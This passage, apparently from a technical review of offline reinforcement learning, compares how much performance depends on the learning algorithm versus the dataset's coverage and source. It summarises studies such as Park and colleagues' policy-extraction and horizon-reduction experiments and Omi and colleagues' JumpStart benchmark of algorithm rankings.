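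On two of D4RL's walking robots, where the recordings are narrower, plain FB reached 10% of CQL's score. Pessimism about values made it 6.8 times better, though still worse than CQL. In another test, the researchers took RND's maze recordings and deleted every action that moved left. The remaining data were still enough to reach two goals. FB with pessimism about values reached both, while plain FB reached neither.

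Later algorithms have kept improving results on fixed data. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) simplified FB so that it predicts future visits only for the behaviour policy and then improves on that policy once. This raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average across ten domains. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) reports an average gain of 20% from changing only which practice tasks the learner trains on. By comparison, plain FB in the 2023 study scored 45% higher on RND data than on DIAYN data, although the three figures come from different tests.

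How much the algorithm matters also varies between environments, even when the same method collects the data. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), five of six methods averaged between 653 and 693 on the walker data collected by RND. On RND's data for the Jaco robot arm, scores for reaching one of the targets ranged from 2 to 68. ExORL's exploration algorithms often moved the arm outside its workspace, so useful transitions were probably scarce and a better algorithm could make more difference.

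### Newer ways to collect

Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained FB for a four-legged robot while the robot collected its own data in simulation. When it followed randomly chosen policies, its data drifted towards a narrow range of movements and zero-shot performance fell. Rewarding natural movement stopped the robot from dragging its feet but reduced the variety further, perhaps because standing still scored well. Hu and colleagues then directed exploration towards states that were rare in the data so far, which improved performance. The resulting policies worked on a real robot without more training. Because the robot learned online, the result is more about how to collect data than how to learn from a fixed dataset.

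*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) collects data where the learner is uncertain, as measured by disagreement among several copies of one of FB's networks. This took less data than exploring without regard to the learner. Collecting data with a noisy policy can also help, even without measuring uncertainty. In *DecisionLLM* (2026), a language model trained to make decisions in a maze reached a peak return of 220 with data from a noisy policy and 150 with data from a deterministic one. More variety was not always better, since removing low-reward recordings also improved the model's results.

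Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, repeated ExORL's procedure in simple buildings made of connected rooms. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so a score of −300 means it never did. They used CQL and DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, as learners. The two best collectors were CIC, which learns distinguishable skills, and their own method, ROVER, which spreads out while still revisiting earlier places.

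| Collector | Learner | Goal in room 2 | Goal in room 4 | Goal in room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | CQL | −11 | −21 | −300 |
| CIC | DDPG | −92 | −101 | −143 |
| ROVER | CQL | −11 | −21 | −26 |
| ROVER | DDPG | −54 | −141 | −222 |

With ROVER's data, CQL, the purpose-built offline method, outperformed DDPG for all three goals, the opposite of ExORL's main result. With CIC's data, CQL did better for the nearer goals but not for the farthest. CIC and ROVER reached similar parts of the building, but CIC's data were spread more evenly, while ROVER's were denser near the start and in the corridors. Pratticò and colleagues argue that CQL benefits from well-recorded routes to the goal and DDPG from even coverage. The evidence that DDPG benefits from even coverage is weak, because DDPG's results for the two farthest goals varied enormously over seven training runs.

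They also question ExORL's relabelling step, which assumes that someone can compute the reward from a saved transition. In many tasks with sparse rewards, success shows only when an agent reaches the goal. An offline learner then cannot determine which recorded state was the goal, however much exploratory data it has.

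## Experiments in which the algorithm decides the result

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that one change to the learning algorithm nearly doubles the score on ExORL's recordings of a running walker. Most research on offline reinforcement learning tries to improve the value function, but they suspected that the bottleneck is often policy extraction, the step that turns a learned value function into a policy.

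### One value function, several policies

One experiment used methods that finish training the value function before extracting a policy, so the same value function could be used with different extraction methods. It also varied the amount of data separately for the two steps. If more data for the policy raises the score and more data for the value function doesn't, the policy step is the bottleneck. The experiment covered eight environments and took 15,488 training runs.

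Each environment had two value-learning methods, IQL and a second that was CRL in tasks where the learner has to reach a given goal and SARSA in the others. SARSA is about the simplest option, since it only estimates how well the behaviour policy would do.

There were three extraction methods. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which IQL originally used, clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those that look good. It looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over the data, of

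exp( α(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a | s)

V(s) is the estimated value of the state, so Q − V measures how much better an action is than usual. A larger α makes the cloning more selective. DDPG+BC instead maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a | s)

where μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s. The Q term pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated values, whether or not anyone recorded them, and the log term is ordinary behaviour cloning. Here a larger α means more cloning. The third method, SfBC, samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

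These are some of the scores, averaged over all the amounts of data:

| Task | Value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run (ExORL) | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, run (ExORL) | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Hopper (D4RL) | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| | SARSA | 56 | 61 | 50 |
| Large ant maze (D4RL) | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
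| | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same IQL value function, replacing AWR with DDPG+BC raised the walker's score from 99 to 191. Replacing IQL with SARSA then raised it only to 193. The extraction method accounts for about 99% of the variance in the two walker rows, and the value method for less than 1%. In the ant maze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the end of a long route, the value method accounts for 87% of the variance. SARSA learned nothing useful there, so no extraction method could help.

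Across all the environments, DDPG+BC performed about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 combinations. Park and colleagues chose the best setting for each method and amount of data, so the table compares the methods at their best, and a user without a simulator would probably do worse. All the tasks have continuous actions. With a short list of possible actions, a learner can take the action with the highest estimated value and needs no separate extraction step.

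### Why AWR wastes data

In the earlier torque example, the recorded torques range evenly from −1 to 1 and the estimated value rises by one point per unit. AWR's policy settles on the weighted average of the recorded torques. Uneven weights also reduce the amount of data that effectively counts:

| α | Torque chosen by AWR | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10% |
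| 100 | 0.99 | 1% |

AWR gets close to the best torque only by ignoring nearly all the recordings. DDPG+BC weights every transition equally. With the policy's standard deviation fixed at 1, it maximises μ − αμ²/2 plus a constant. The maximum is at μ = 1/α, and the motor's limit caps the torque at 1, so any α up to 1 gives the full torque.

With 100,000 transitions from the ant maze, Park and colleagues found severe overfitting when AWR weighted the actions strongly. On the walker, AWR stayed weak even at α = 100. They also point out that AWR's weights are always positive, so training can raise the probability of bad actions as well as good ones. If each state appears only once in the data, a large network can memorise every recorded action and do no better than plain cloning.

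Extra data can look useless when the algorithm makes poor use of it. In a version of the ant maze with many goals, AWR's score depended mainly on the amount of data for the policy, whatever the value of α, and extra data for the value function did little. DDPG+BC with α = 1 benefited from both and did well even with 100,000 transitions. Someone who had tried only AWR might have concluded that collecting more data to improve the value function wasn't worthwhile.

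### The same study's evidence for coverage

Park and colleagues then asked where the finished policies go wrong. They measured each policy's error by comparing its actions with those of a near-optimal policy in three sets of states: those in the training data, recorded states held out from training, and states the policy reached when it ran in the simulator. They tracked these errors as IQL continued learning online in six D4RL tasks. In many of the tasks, the error fell in the states the policy itself reached and stayed flat in the other two sets. The error in the states the policy reached was also the best predictor of performance.

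Park and colleagues conclude that current algorithms may already do about as well as they can on recorded states, and that performance depends mostly on what happens in other states. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because an error can stay flat without being small. As they acknowledge, distance from an expert's action is also a poor measure of quality when several actions are equally good.

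If policies fail outside the data, wider data should help. Park and colleagues tested this by recording an expert with different amounts of random noise in its actions, in the ant maze and in a task where a simulated hand turns a pen. IQL generally did better with the noisier recordings, even though the actions in them were worse. The researchers advise anyone collecting data to put coverage ahead of quality, particularly around the states a good policy would visit. But the extraction method still mattered. With small datasets in the maze, DDPG+BC did better than AWR, which failed to make full use of the value function.

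The algorithm can also make up for some of the missing coverage. One remedy adds a single line of code when the policy runs:

a ← a + β ∇Q(s, a)

This method shifts each action in the direction that most increases its estimated value. It outperformed ordinary IQL on many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Another remedy freezes the value function and keeps training the policy on the states it encounters, which stretches the definition of offline learning. Park and colleagues also re-encoded the robot's position in the maze without adding information. This substantially improved plain behavioral cloning, and the gain came from better performance on states outside the dataset.

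Both sides of the debate can cite this study because one half compares algorithms on given data, the other compares datasets with IQL as the value learner, and both find large differences. Neither half compares the gains from improving the algorithm and improving the dataset with the same resources. The results do suggest that the benefit of each depends on the other. DDPG+BC nearly doubled AWR's score on the walker's exploratory recordings but made at most a small difference on the hopper's narrower ones. Someone using AWR would therefore see little reason to collect exploratory data, and someone who tested only on the hopper would see DDPG+BC as a minor improvement.

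### A billion transitions

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a standard algorithm can solve hard tasks when given enough data, as it should if data matters most. The experiments used up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount, on four of the hardest tasks in the OGBench family. In three, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes or solve a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and in the fourth, a simulated humanoid has to cross a giant maze. Scripted policies produced the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places, without knowing the test goals. The researchers gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images to rule out other difficulties.

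The experiments began with four standard methods: cloning, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC, a close relative of TD3+BC. None of them solved all four tasks, and all four scored zero on the cubes with every amount of data. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of SAC+BC and two methods that shorten the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the algorithm has to reason.

| Task | Method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
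|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-button puzzle | SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| | n-step SAC+BC | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| | SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Eight cubes | SAC+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | n-step SAC+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SHARSA | 0 | 16 | 36 | 21 |

SAC+BC did not improve on the puzzle when it had a thousand times more data. It solved one of the five test goals most of the time and never solved the other four. The recordings contained the necessary information, since SHARSA learned to solve nearly all the goals from one hundredth of the largest dataset. The standard methods also generally improved with more data on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, where the same kind of script had collected the recordings.

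The researchers tried nine other remedies on the billion-transition datasets, including networks with up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, larger batches and longer training. Some of these helped in the maze, but none worked as well overall as shortening the horizon.

Their explanation is that errors build up over a long route. As in the corridor example, an error in one value spreads to earlier steps, and each further update can add its own. Suppose every update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction. Over 4,096 steps without discounting, the total error reaches about 41. An n-step method adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

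target = r₀ + r₁ + ⋯ + rₙ₋₁ + max over a′ of Q(sₙ, a′)

With n = 64, the same route takes 64 updates and the error is only 0.64.

Park and colleagues tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states that each have one correct action. A wrong action sends the learner back to the start. They trained DQN on data that covered every state and action evenly, so missing data could not explain a failure. As the row grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary DQN's success rate fell faster than that of a 64-step version. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. However, the two versions learned from differently arranged data. The 64-step version needed unbroken runs of actions, while ordinary DQN was trained on single transitions because it did worse on runs.

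SHARSA also shortens the horizon for the policy. A cloned policy proposes 32 intermediate goals, 25 steps ahead in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. A value function picks the best one, and a second cloned policy chooses the actions to reach it. Shortening the policy's horizon matters on the cube tasks, where n-step SAC+BC, which shortens only the value function's horizon, never succeeded. Even a hierarchical version of plain cloning reached 27% on them with a billion transitions.

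These methods also depend on the data. Both SHARSA and n-step returns assume that short stretches of the recordings are close to optimal, which is plausible for a script that moves a cube competently to a random place but less so for random joint movements. Both methods also need intact episodes. More data didn't always improve SHARSA, which dropped from 36% to 21% on the cubes.

### Learning from early attempts

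In-context reinforcement learning can test whether a better objective makes up for poorer training data. A Transformer trains on histories from many related tasks, then has to improve at a new task by reading its own recent attempts, without any change to its weights. The standard method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the model to imitate another agent's learning process by predicting the next action in that agent's recorded learning history.

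Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the same kind of Transformer but trained it to estimate values. They used more than 150 datasets from grid worlds and simulated robots, and varied the number of training tasks, the number of histories per task and the stage of learning the recordings came from. They scored each method by its average performance over successive attempts at a new task, relative to an expert. In the grid worlds, on goals that weren't in the training data, CQL, IQL and DQN beat Algorithm Distillation by an average of 28.8%, 23.7% and 16.6% respectively.

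The gap was large on recordings from the first third of learning, when the recorded agents still performed poorly. Algorithm Distillation never scored above 0.4 on these, and DQN did best. In the harder grid world, where the agent has to find a key and then a door, the value-based methods also performed much better with a single history per task. With enough different tasks, they did nearly as well with one history per task as with five.

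In another test, the researchers used 1% of a published dataset for XLand-MiniGrid, a large family of small puzzles. Algorithm Distillation's average return in the last episode was 0.21 and IQL's was 0.45. The team that published the dataset had reached about 0.4 with Algorithm Distillation, using a hundred times as much data and more than three times as many attempts at each new task. This suggests that the new objective helped about as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have. But the 1% sample kept only the first third of each history, which particularly disadvantages Algorithm Distillation because it learns by imitating improvement. The value-based models also received two extra inputs, the step number and a signal for the end of an episode, so the objective wasn't the only change. Algorithm Distillation, however, got more tuning.

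However, Algorithm Distillation did slightly better than CQL and IQL in a small grid with few training tasks and one history for each. It also kept up with them on recordings from the last third of learning, where copying is a reasonable strategy. On the simulated robots, Algorithm Distillation did better than TD3, which has no protection against unrecorded actions. TD3+BC and IQL did better than Algorithm Distillation in most cases. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that coverage is less of a problem in the small grids.

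### How much of the progress was implementation detail

A new algorithm usually comes with a new network, new settings and new code, so a better score doesn't show that the new idea caused the improvement. ReBRAC, the re-engineered version of TD3+BC, is an example. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced it, reports the expected score on D4RL's hammering tasks when a user tries several policies in the simulator and keeps the best.

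| Policies tried | Expert data: TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | Cloned data: TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 128.7 | 101.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 129.3 | 124.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 105.7 | 129.6 | 130.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 119.2 | 129.8 | 132.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

On the expert data, ReBRAC leads TD3+BC by 42 points when the user tries one policy and by 13 when the user tries five, so trying more settings removes about two-thirds of its advantage. IQL leads until the user has tried three policies, after which ReBRAC is slightly ahead. With a single policy, the standard deviation is about 50 points for both ReBRAC and TD3+BC. On the cloned data, ReBRAC's lead over TD3+BC grows with tuning, from about 3 points to 10, so its design changes seem to add something that tuning TD3+BC doesn't.

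Jackson and colleagues applied their evaluation procedure to ten existing algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. At one or more testing budgets, ReBRAC ranked first on five datasets and IQL on four. Outside the walking-robot tasks, three methods that learn a model of the environment, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth or beat plain cloning. Their developers originally tested them only on simulated walking robots, so their published gains may have come partly from settings that suited those tasks.

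Testing more policies didn't always lead to a better choice. On the hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. A user who tested each policy once was therefore more likely to pick a bad one as the number of candidates grew. Published comparisons usually assume that the user knows each policy's true average, which hides this problem.

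To separate the effects of algorithmic ideas from those of their code, Jackson and colleagues put the components of most of these algorithms into one program, where changing the settings turns one method into another. They then replaced ReBRAC's cloning term with AWR's weighted version. The combination, TD3-AWR, beat ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets and lost to it at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven. In a second experiment, they kept MOPO's model of the environment and trained the policy with ReBRAC's method. This combination beat the older model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

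TD3-AWR keeps the term that pushes actions towards higher values and uses AWR's weights only to select which recorded actions to stay close to, so it can still move beyond a weighted average of the data. Its success therefore need not contradict Park and colleagues' advice never to use AWR.

These comparisons suggest that implementation details can matter as much as the difference between two named algorithms, though they don't measure how much past progress came from such details. In the horizon experiments, too, SHARSA learned faster and performed better when its value functions used a classification loss instead of the usual squared error. If careful engineering explains much of the progress, individual new methods deserve less credit, but data doesn't automatically deserve more, because that engineering is still part of the algorithm.

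### Whether coverage has to come first

Someone who puts data first could reply that algorithms matter only once coverage is adequate. A weak form of this claim is certainly true, as the corridor example showed. The stronger form is that below some level of coverage, all reasonable algorithms do about equally badly, so the data has to be improved first.

The puzzle results seem to support the stronger version. With a million transitions, SHARSA solved nothing and SAC+BC did slightly better. Shortening the horizon gave an advantage only at ten million. This may be partly due to the settings, which Park and colleagues tuned on the largest datasets. Ten million transitions are still far from complete coverage. The arm presses a button about once every hundred steps, so the data contain about 100,000 presses, while the 20 on-off buttons have about a million possible patterns. SHARSA solved 95%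 of the test attempts after seeing at most a tenth of those patterns.

The result was different in the humanoid maze, where Double SHARSA, a variant that also uses estimated values to choose individual actions, was already far ahead with the smallest dataset.

| Method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 3 | 25 | 36 |
| n-step SAC+BC | 1 | 82 | 91 |
| CRL | 40 | 84 | 76 |
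| Double SHARSA | 53 | 85 | 68 |

Double SHARSA did better with a million transitions than SAC+BC did with a hundred million. A million transitions may provide adequate coverage of the maze but not of the puzzle, but this explanation needs a definition of "adequate" that doesn't depend on which algorithm succeeds. Otherwise any success on a small dataset would prove that its coverage was adequate, and no experiment could count against the claim.

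The benefit also depends on the kind of algorithm. DDPG+BC and SHARSA make better use of information already in the data, so they help little when there isn't much of it. Pessimism protects against gaps in the data, so it can help most when data are scarce, as it did in the zero-shot tests on ExORL's recordings. A team with poor coverage and no way to collect more data would have gained most from the algorithm there, even though the data-first argument holds that the algorithm should matter least in that situation.

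## How the choice of datasets changes the ranking of algorithms

If an algorithm's benefit depends on the data, a ranking of algorithms from one collection of datasets may not hold for another. The people who assemble a benchmark may then unintentionally determine which algorithm ranks first. Several small studies since 2021 have found rankings that change in this way, and Omi and colleagues tested for the effect on a much larger scale with their 160,000 policies.

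### Human and machine recordings

Early offline benchmarks relied heavily on recordings of trained programs. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared such recordings with human ones. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. The machine recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent at many stages of its training, so they mix good and bad attempts. One experienced person supplied 200 demonstrations by remote control, and six people of varying skill supplied another 300. These are the success rates, in per cent:

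| Recordings | Cloning | BC-RNN | HBC | IRIS | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 65 | 69 | 41 | 48 | 75 | 1 |
| One skilled person | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| Six people | 86 | 100 | 91 | 93 | 63 | 22 |

(BC-RNN is cloning with a memory of recent observations. HBC and IRIS also model how actions unfold over time.)

BCQ does best on the machine-generated recordings but comes fifth out of six on both sets of human recordings. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people don't act only on what they see at the moment, which favours methods with a memory. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because plain behavioural cloning has none either and still beats BCQ on the human data.

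The damage from poor demonstrations also depended on the algorithm. When the researchers replaced 100 demonstrations from the two best operators with 100 from the two worst, plain cloning fell from 83% to 57%, but BC-RNN fell only from 99% to 92%. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, both lost more than 25 percentage points.

The same demonstrations can produce different rankings depending on what the learner observes. In the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, plain cloning beat BC-RNN by 29% to 19% when the learner received exact object positions. With camera images, BC-RNN won by 67% to 20%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of three training runs, so small gaps mean little.

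### The same recordings with different rewards

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) reversed the ranking of CQL and Decision Transformer by changing when rewards appear in the data, while keeping the states and actions the same. They took nine of D4RL's walking-robot datasets, which give a reward at every step, and made a second version of each that gives the total reward at the last step. CQL's average score fell from 84 to 41, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 78 to 77.

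SACo and trajectory quality, the two measures that Schweighofer and colleagues used, don't depend on when a reward arrives. They are therefore identical for both versions and can't explain the reversal. Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers delayed the rewards. The final reward depends on the entire episode, so a value function that takes only the current state as input can't predict it well, a problem that Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge.

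Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made rewards sparse in a different way. They gave a reward of 1 to the best quarter of a four-legged robot's episodes and 0 to the rest. On the medium-expert data, this reversed the order completely:

| Rewards | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 124 | 107 | 90 |
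| Best quarter of episodes only | 86 | 103 | 121 |

On the medium and medium-replay data, however, CQL had the highest average with sparse rewards, though its lead was small compared with the variation across four training runs. Sparse rewards alone are therefore not a good reason to choose Decision Transformer. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also notes that Bhargava and colleagues based their recommendation on a comparison with only plain cloning and CQL.

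### Two benchmarks with different leaders

For some years, researchers who tested on D4RL often ignored algorithms developed on another benchmark, RL Unplugged, and vice versa. Most D4RL datasets come from one or more fixed policies, while RL Unplugged samples everything an agent did as it learned. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran the same algorithms on both. These are some of the total scores, on a different scale for each benchmark:

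| Algorithm | D4RL, nine walking-robot datasets | RL Unplugged, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CQL+ | 718 | 2,077 |
| CRR+ | 704 | 3,000 |
| IQL | 690 | 3,077 |
| TD3+BC | 598 | 2,426 |
| Cloning | 470 | 1,730 |
| MuZero | 140 | 3,160 |
| SAC | 91 | 3,090 |

(The plus signs mark versions that Kang and colleagues improved. MuZero plans with a learned model of the environment, and SAC is a standard online method. Neither has any special protection against unrecorded actions.)

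Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of algorithms and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kang and colleagues' full results cover nine methods, which make 36 pairs. The two benchmarks agree on 16 pairs and disagree on 20, so tau is −0.11. Without MuZero and SAC, the two unprotected methods, they agree on 15 of 21 pairs and tau rises to 0.43, so most of the disagreement comes from those two. This fits ExORL, where plain TD3 did well on varied data. MuZero's D4RL scores show the same pattern, at 30 to 42 on the three medium-replay datasets and no more than 25 on the other six.

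Kang and colleagues also changed the ranking while keeping the data fixed. The original CRR scored a total of 525 on the nine walking-robot datasets, compared with 692 for IQL. CRR+, a version with better implementation choices, overtook IQL with 702. The two most important changes were using the lower of two value estimates and normalising the signals between the network's layers.

### Ten algorithms on 114 datasets

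JumpStart, by Omi and colleagues, covers far more datasets and tunes the algorithms far more heavily. Half of its 114 datasets are for continuous control, including walking robots, mazes, a simulated hand and a kitchen robot. The other half are for Atari games. Cloning, cloning of the best episodes, BCQ, CQL and Decision Transformer ran on both halves. IQL, ReBRAC and three methods that predict blocks of actions (ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy) ran only on continuous control.

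For each pairing of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried up to 200 settings, which produced 162,864 policies and took nearly a million GPU-hours. They tested the final version of each policy on 100 episodes and scored the algorithm by the average of its best quarter of settings. The comparison therefore shows how the algorithms perform when well tuned rather than on a first attempt.

To combine scores across datasets, Omi and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For example, the interquartile mean of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 11 is 0.55, while the ordinary mean is about 1.8. The study does include scores this extreme. Several algorithms score 11.13 on a pole-balancing dataset because they do so much better than the poor policy that produced the data. They also report the optimality gap, which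 is the average shortfall from a score of 1, with any score above 1 counted as 1.

ACT came first overall on continuous control. Cloning the best episodes came first on Atari, where all the recordings come from a trained expert, so the copied behavior is good. CQL came last on continuous control but third of five on Atari. BCQ led in the point mazes, where a dot must reach a goal, but its interquartile mean on Atari was only 0.05.

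### How often a smaller benchmark names another winner

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of tasks can decide which language model ranks first. The paper ranked about 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in the SuperGLUE benchmark. These 70 sets produced six different winners. *Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers word their claims, lists related findings from later work, including one on dataset selection in time-series forecasting.

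Omi and colleagues ran a similar test on their 57 continuous-control datasets. They drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and checked whether an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. These are realistic benchmark sizes, since the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 datasets for continuous control.

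A researcher who picks the datasets deliberately can change the ranking much more. Among their 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found a subset of 12 datasets that puts ACT clearly first, one of 10 that favours Decision Transformer and another of 12 that favours BCQ. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers may also fit the benchmark to the method inadvertently in fields where they choose their own tasks, such as reinforcement learning.

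A subset of 25 datasets contains nearly half of the full collection, so its ranking of algorithms is bound to resemble the full collection's. It could agree much less with rankings on datasets outside the collection, so the falling percentages don't show that 25 datasets are enough to rank algorithms in general.

The winner can change even when the algorithms perform almost equally well. On the collection's 28 datasets for walking robots and similar simulated bodies, seven of the ten algorithms have interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, so a small change in which datasets are included can reorder them. The differences are larger on the six ant-maze datasets, where plain cloning scores 0.22 and ACT scores 0.88.

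### Where the recordings came from

Omi and colleagues also grouped the 57 datasets by what produced the recordings. The leader in each group, by interquartile mean, was:

| Source of the recordings | Datasets | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted controller | 8 | BCQ |
| Human | 7 | ACT |
| Planner combined with a trained policy | 6 | ACT |
| Policy that imitates other recordings ("cloned") | 4 | Decision Transformer |

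The rankings from different sources were only weakly correlated. Averaged over the ten pairs of sources, Kendall's tau was 0.17 for the interquartile mean and 0.16 for the optimality gap. For random groups of the same sizes, tau averaged about 0.26. The researchers conclude that rankings transfer unusually poorly between sources, including between different kinds of machine-generated data.

The effect of the source itself looks smaller when counted in pairs of algorithms. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on about 22 or 23 of them. With a tau of 0.17, rankings from different sources agree on about 26 pairs, while rankings from random groups, with a tau of 0.26, agree on about 28. Most of the disagreement between sources therefore also appears between random groups, probably because four to eight datasets are too few for a stable ranking.

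The effect of the data source is also hard to separate from the effect of the task, because all eight scripted datasets come from point mazes and all six planner-assisted ones come from ant mazes. BCQ's lead on scripted data is therefore the same result as its lead in point mazes, and the cause could be the maze, the script or both.

The simulated hand avoids this problem because each of its four tasks has human, cloned and expert recordings. These are some of the scores for opening a door, where 1 means matching the average return of the data:

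| Recordings | ACT | Decision Transformer | Cloning, best episodes | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cloned | 0.06 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

On the same task, ACT is far ahead with the human recordings but far behind with the cloned dataset. About half of the cloned dataset is human and expert demonstrations, and the rest comes from a policy that imitates them imperfectly. Decision Transformer can be conditioned on a high return, and filtered cloning discards the worst episodes, so both can avoid imitating the failures. This probably explains their advantage on the cloned dataset, though nobody tested it. With expert recordings, all four algorithms do equally well.

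### Tuning as a third factor

The ranking also depends on the algorithms' settings. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between repeated runs of the same setting in 92% of the pairings of algorithm and dataset, or 83% with outliers removed. A study that tries only a few settings but runs each many times can therefore measure a badly tuned algorithm precisely. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

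Scores and rankings settle at different speeds. In continuous control, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the order of the algorithms kept changing after that. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising.

The dataset also affects which hyperparameter matters most. For ACT, the learning rate has the most influence overall, but on several datasets, including one of the kitchen sets and the cloned door recordings, performance depends more on how many actions the policy carries out before it observes the state again. Tuning only the learning rate would therefore handicap ACT on some datasets but not others.

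Full tuning is too expensive for many users, so Omi and colleagues looked for better default settings. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of settings from many environments and took the median value of each. They then tested these defaults on 25 environments that they had left out, using six algorithms:

| Settings | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults of a standard software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
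| New defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning for each dataset | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The new defaults give about half the benefit of full tuning without any testing in the new environment. The other half depends on fitting the settings to the dataset. Full tuning roughly doubles the score, so tuning some algorithms more than others can badly distort a comparison.

### Predicting the right algorithm

If the best algorithm depends on the dataset in a regular way, it should be predictable from the dataset's features. Omi and colleagues trained a recommender on features that a user can observe, such as the source of the recordings, the length of the episodes, the number of state variables and the spread of returns. It predicts a score for each of ten algorithms and recommends the top three. They tested it on environments whose datasets they had excluded from training, and compared it with a baseline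 that always recommends the three algorithms with the best average performance on the remaining datasets.

| | Best on average | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the true top three that it finds | 41% | 49% |
| Datasets where the true winner is among the three | 47% | 63% |
| Score lost after trying all three | 0.091 | 0.030 |

Three algorithms chosen at random would include the winner 30% of the time. The recommender, which learned from only 57 examples, does better than both random choice and the fixed list, but it still misses the winner on more than a third of the datasets.

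The source of the recordings and the average episode length were the most informative features, while dataset size contributed relatively little. The first two also help to identify the environment, so they may partly substitute for knowing the task. But when tested on a source whose data had all been removed, the recommender still included the winner on 64% of the datasets, against 32% for the fixed list. This test left out the 32 datasets from reinforcement learning policies. A similar prediction method, which had done slightly better in the main test, fell to 28%, so the success may depend on the particular method.

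The losses are small compared with the changes in ranking. A user who ignores the dataset and tries the three algorithms that perform best on average loses 0.091, or about 9% of the gap between a random policy and the data's average return. Knowing the dataset reduces that loss by about two-thirds. But the user still has to tune and test three algorithms, which may be impossible without a simulator.

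### A changed ranking and a dominant dataset are different things

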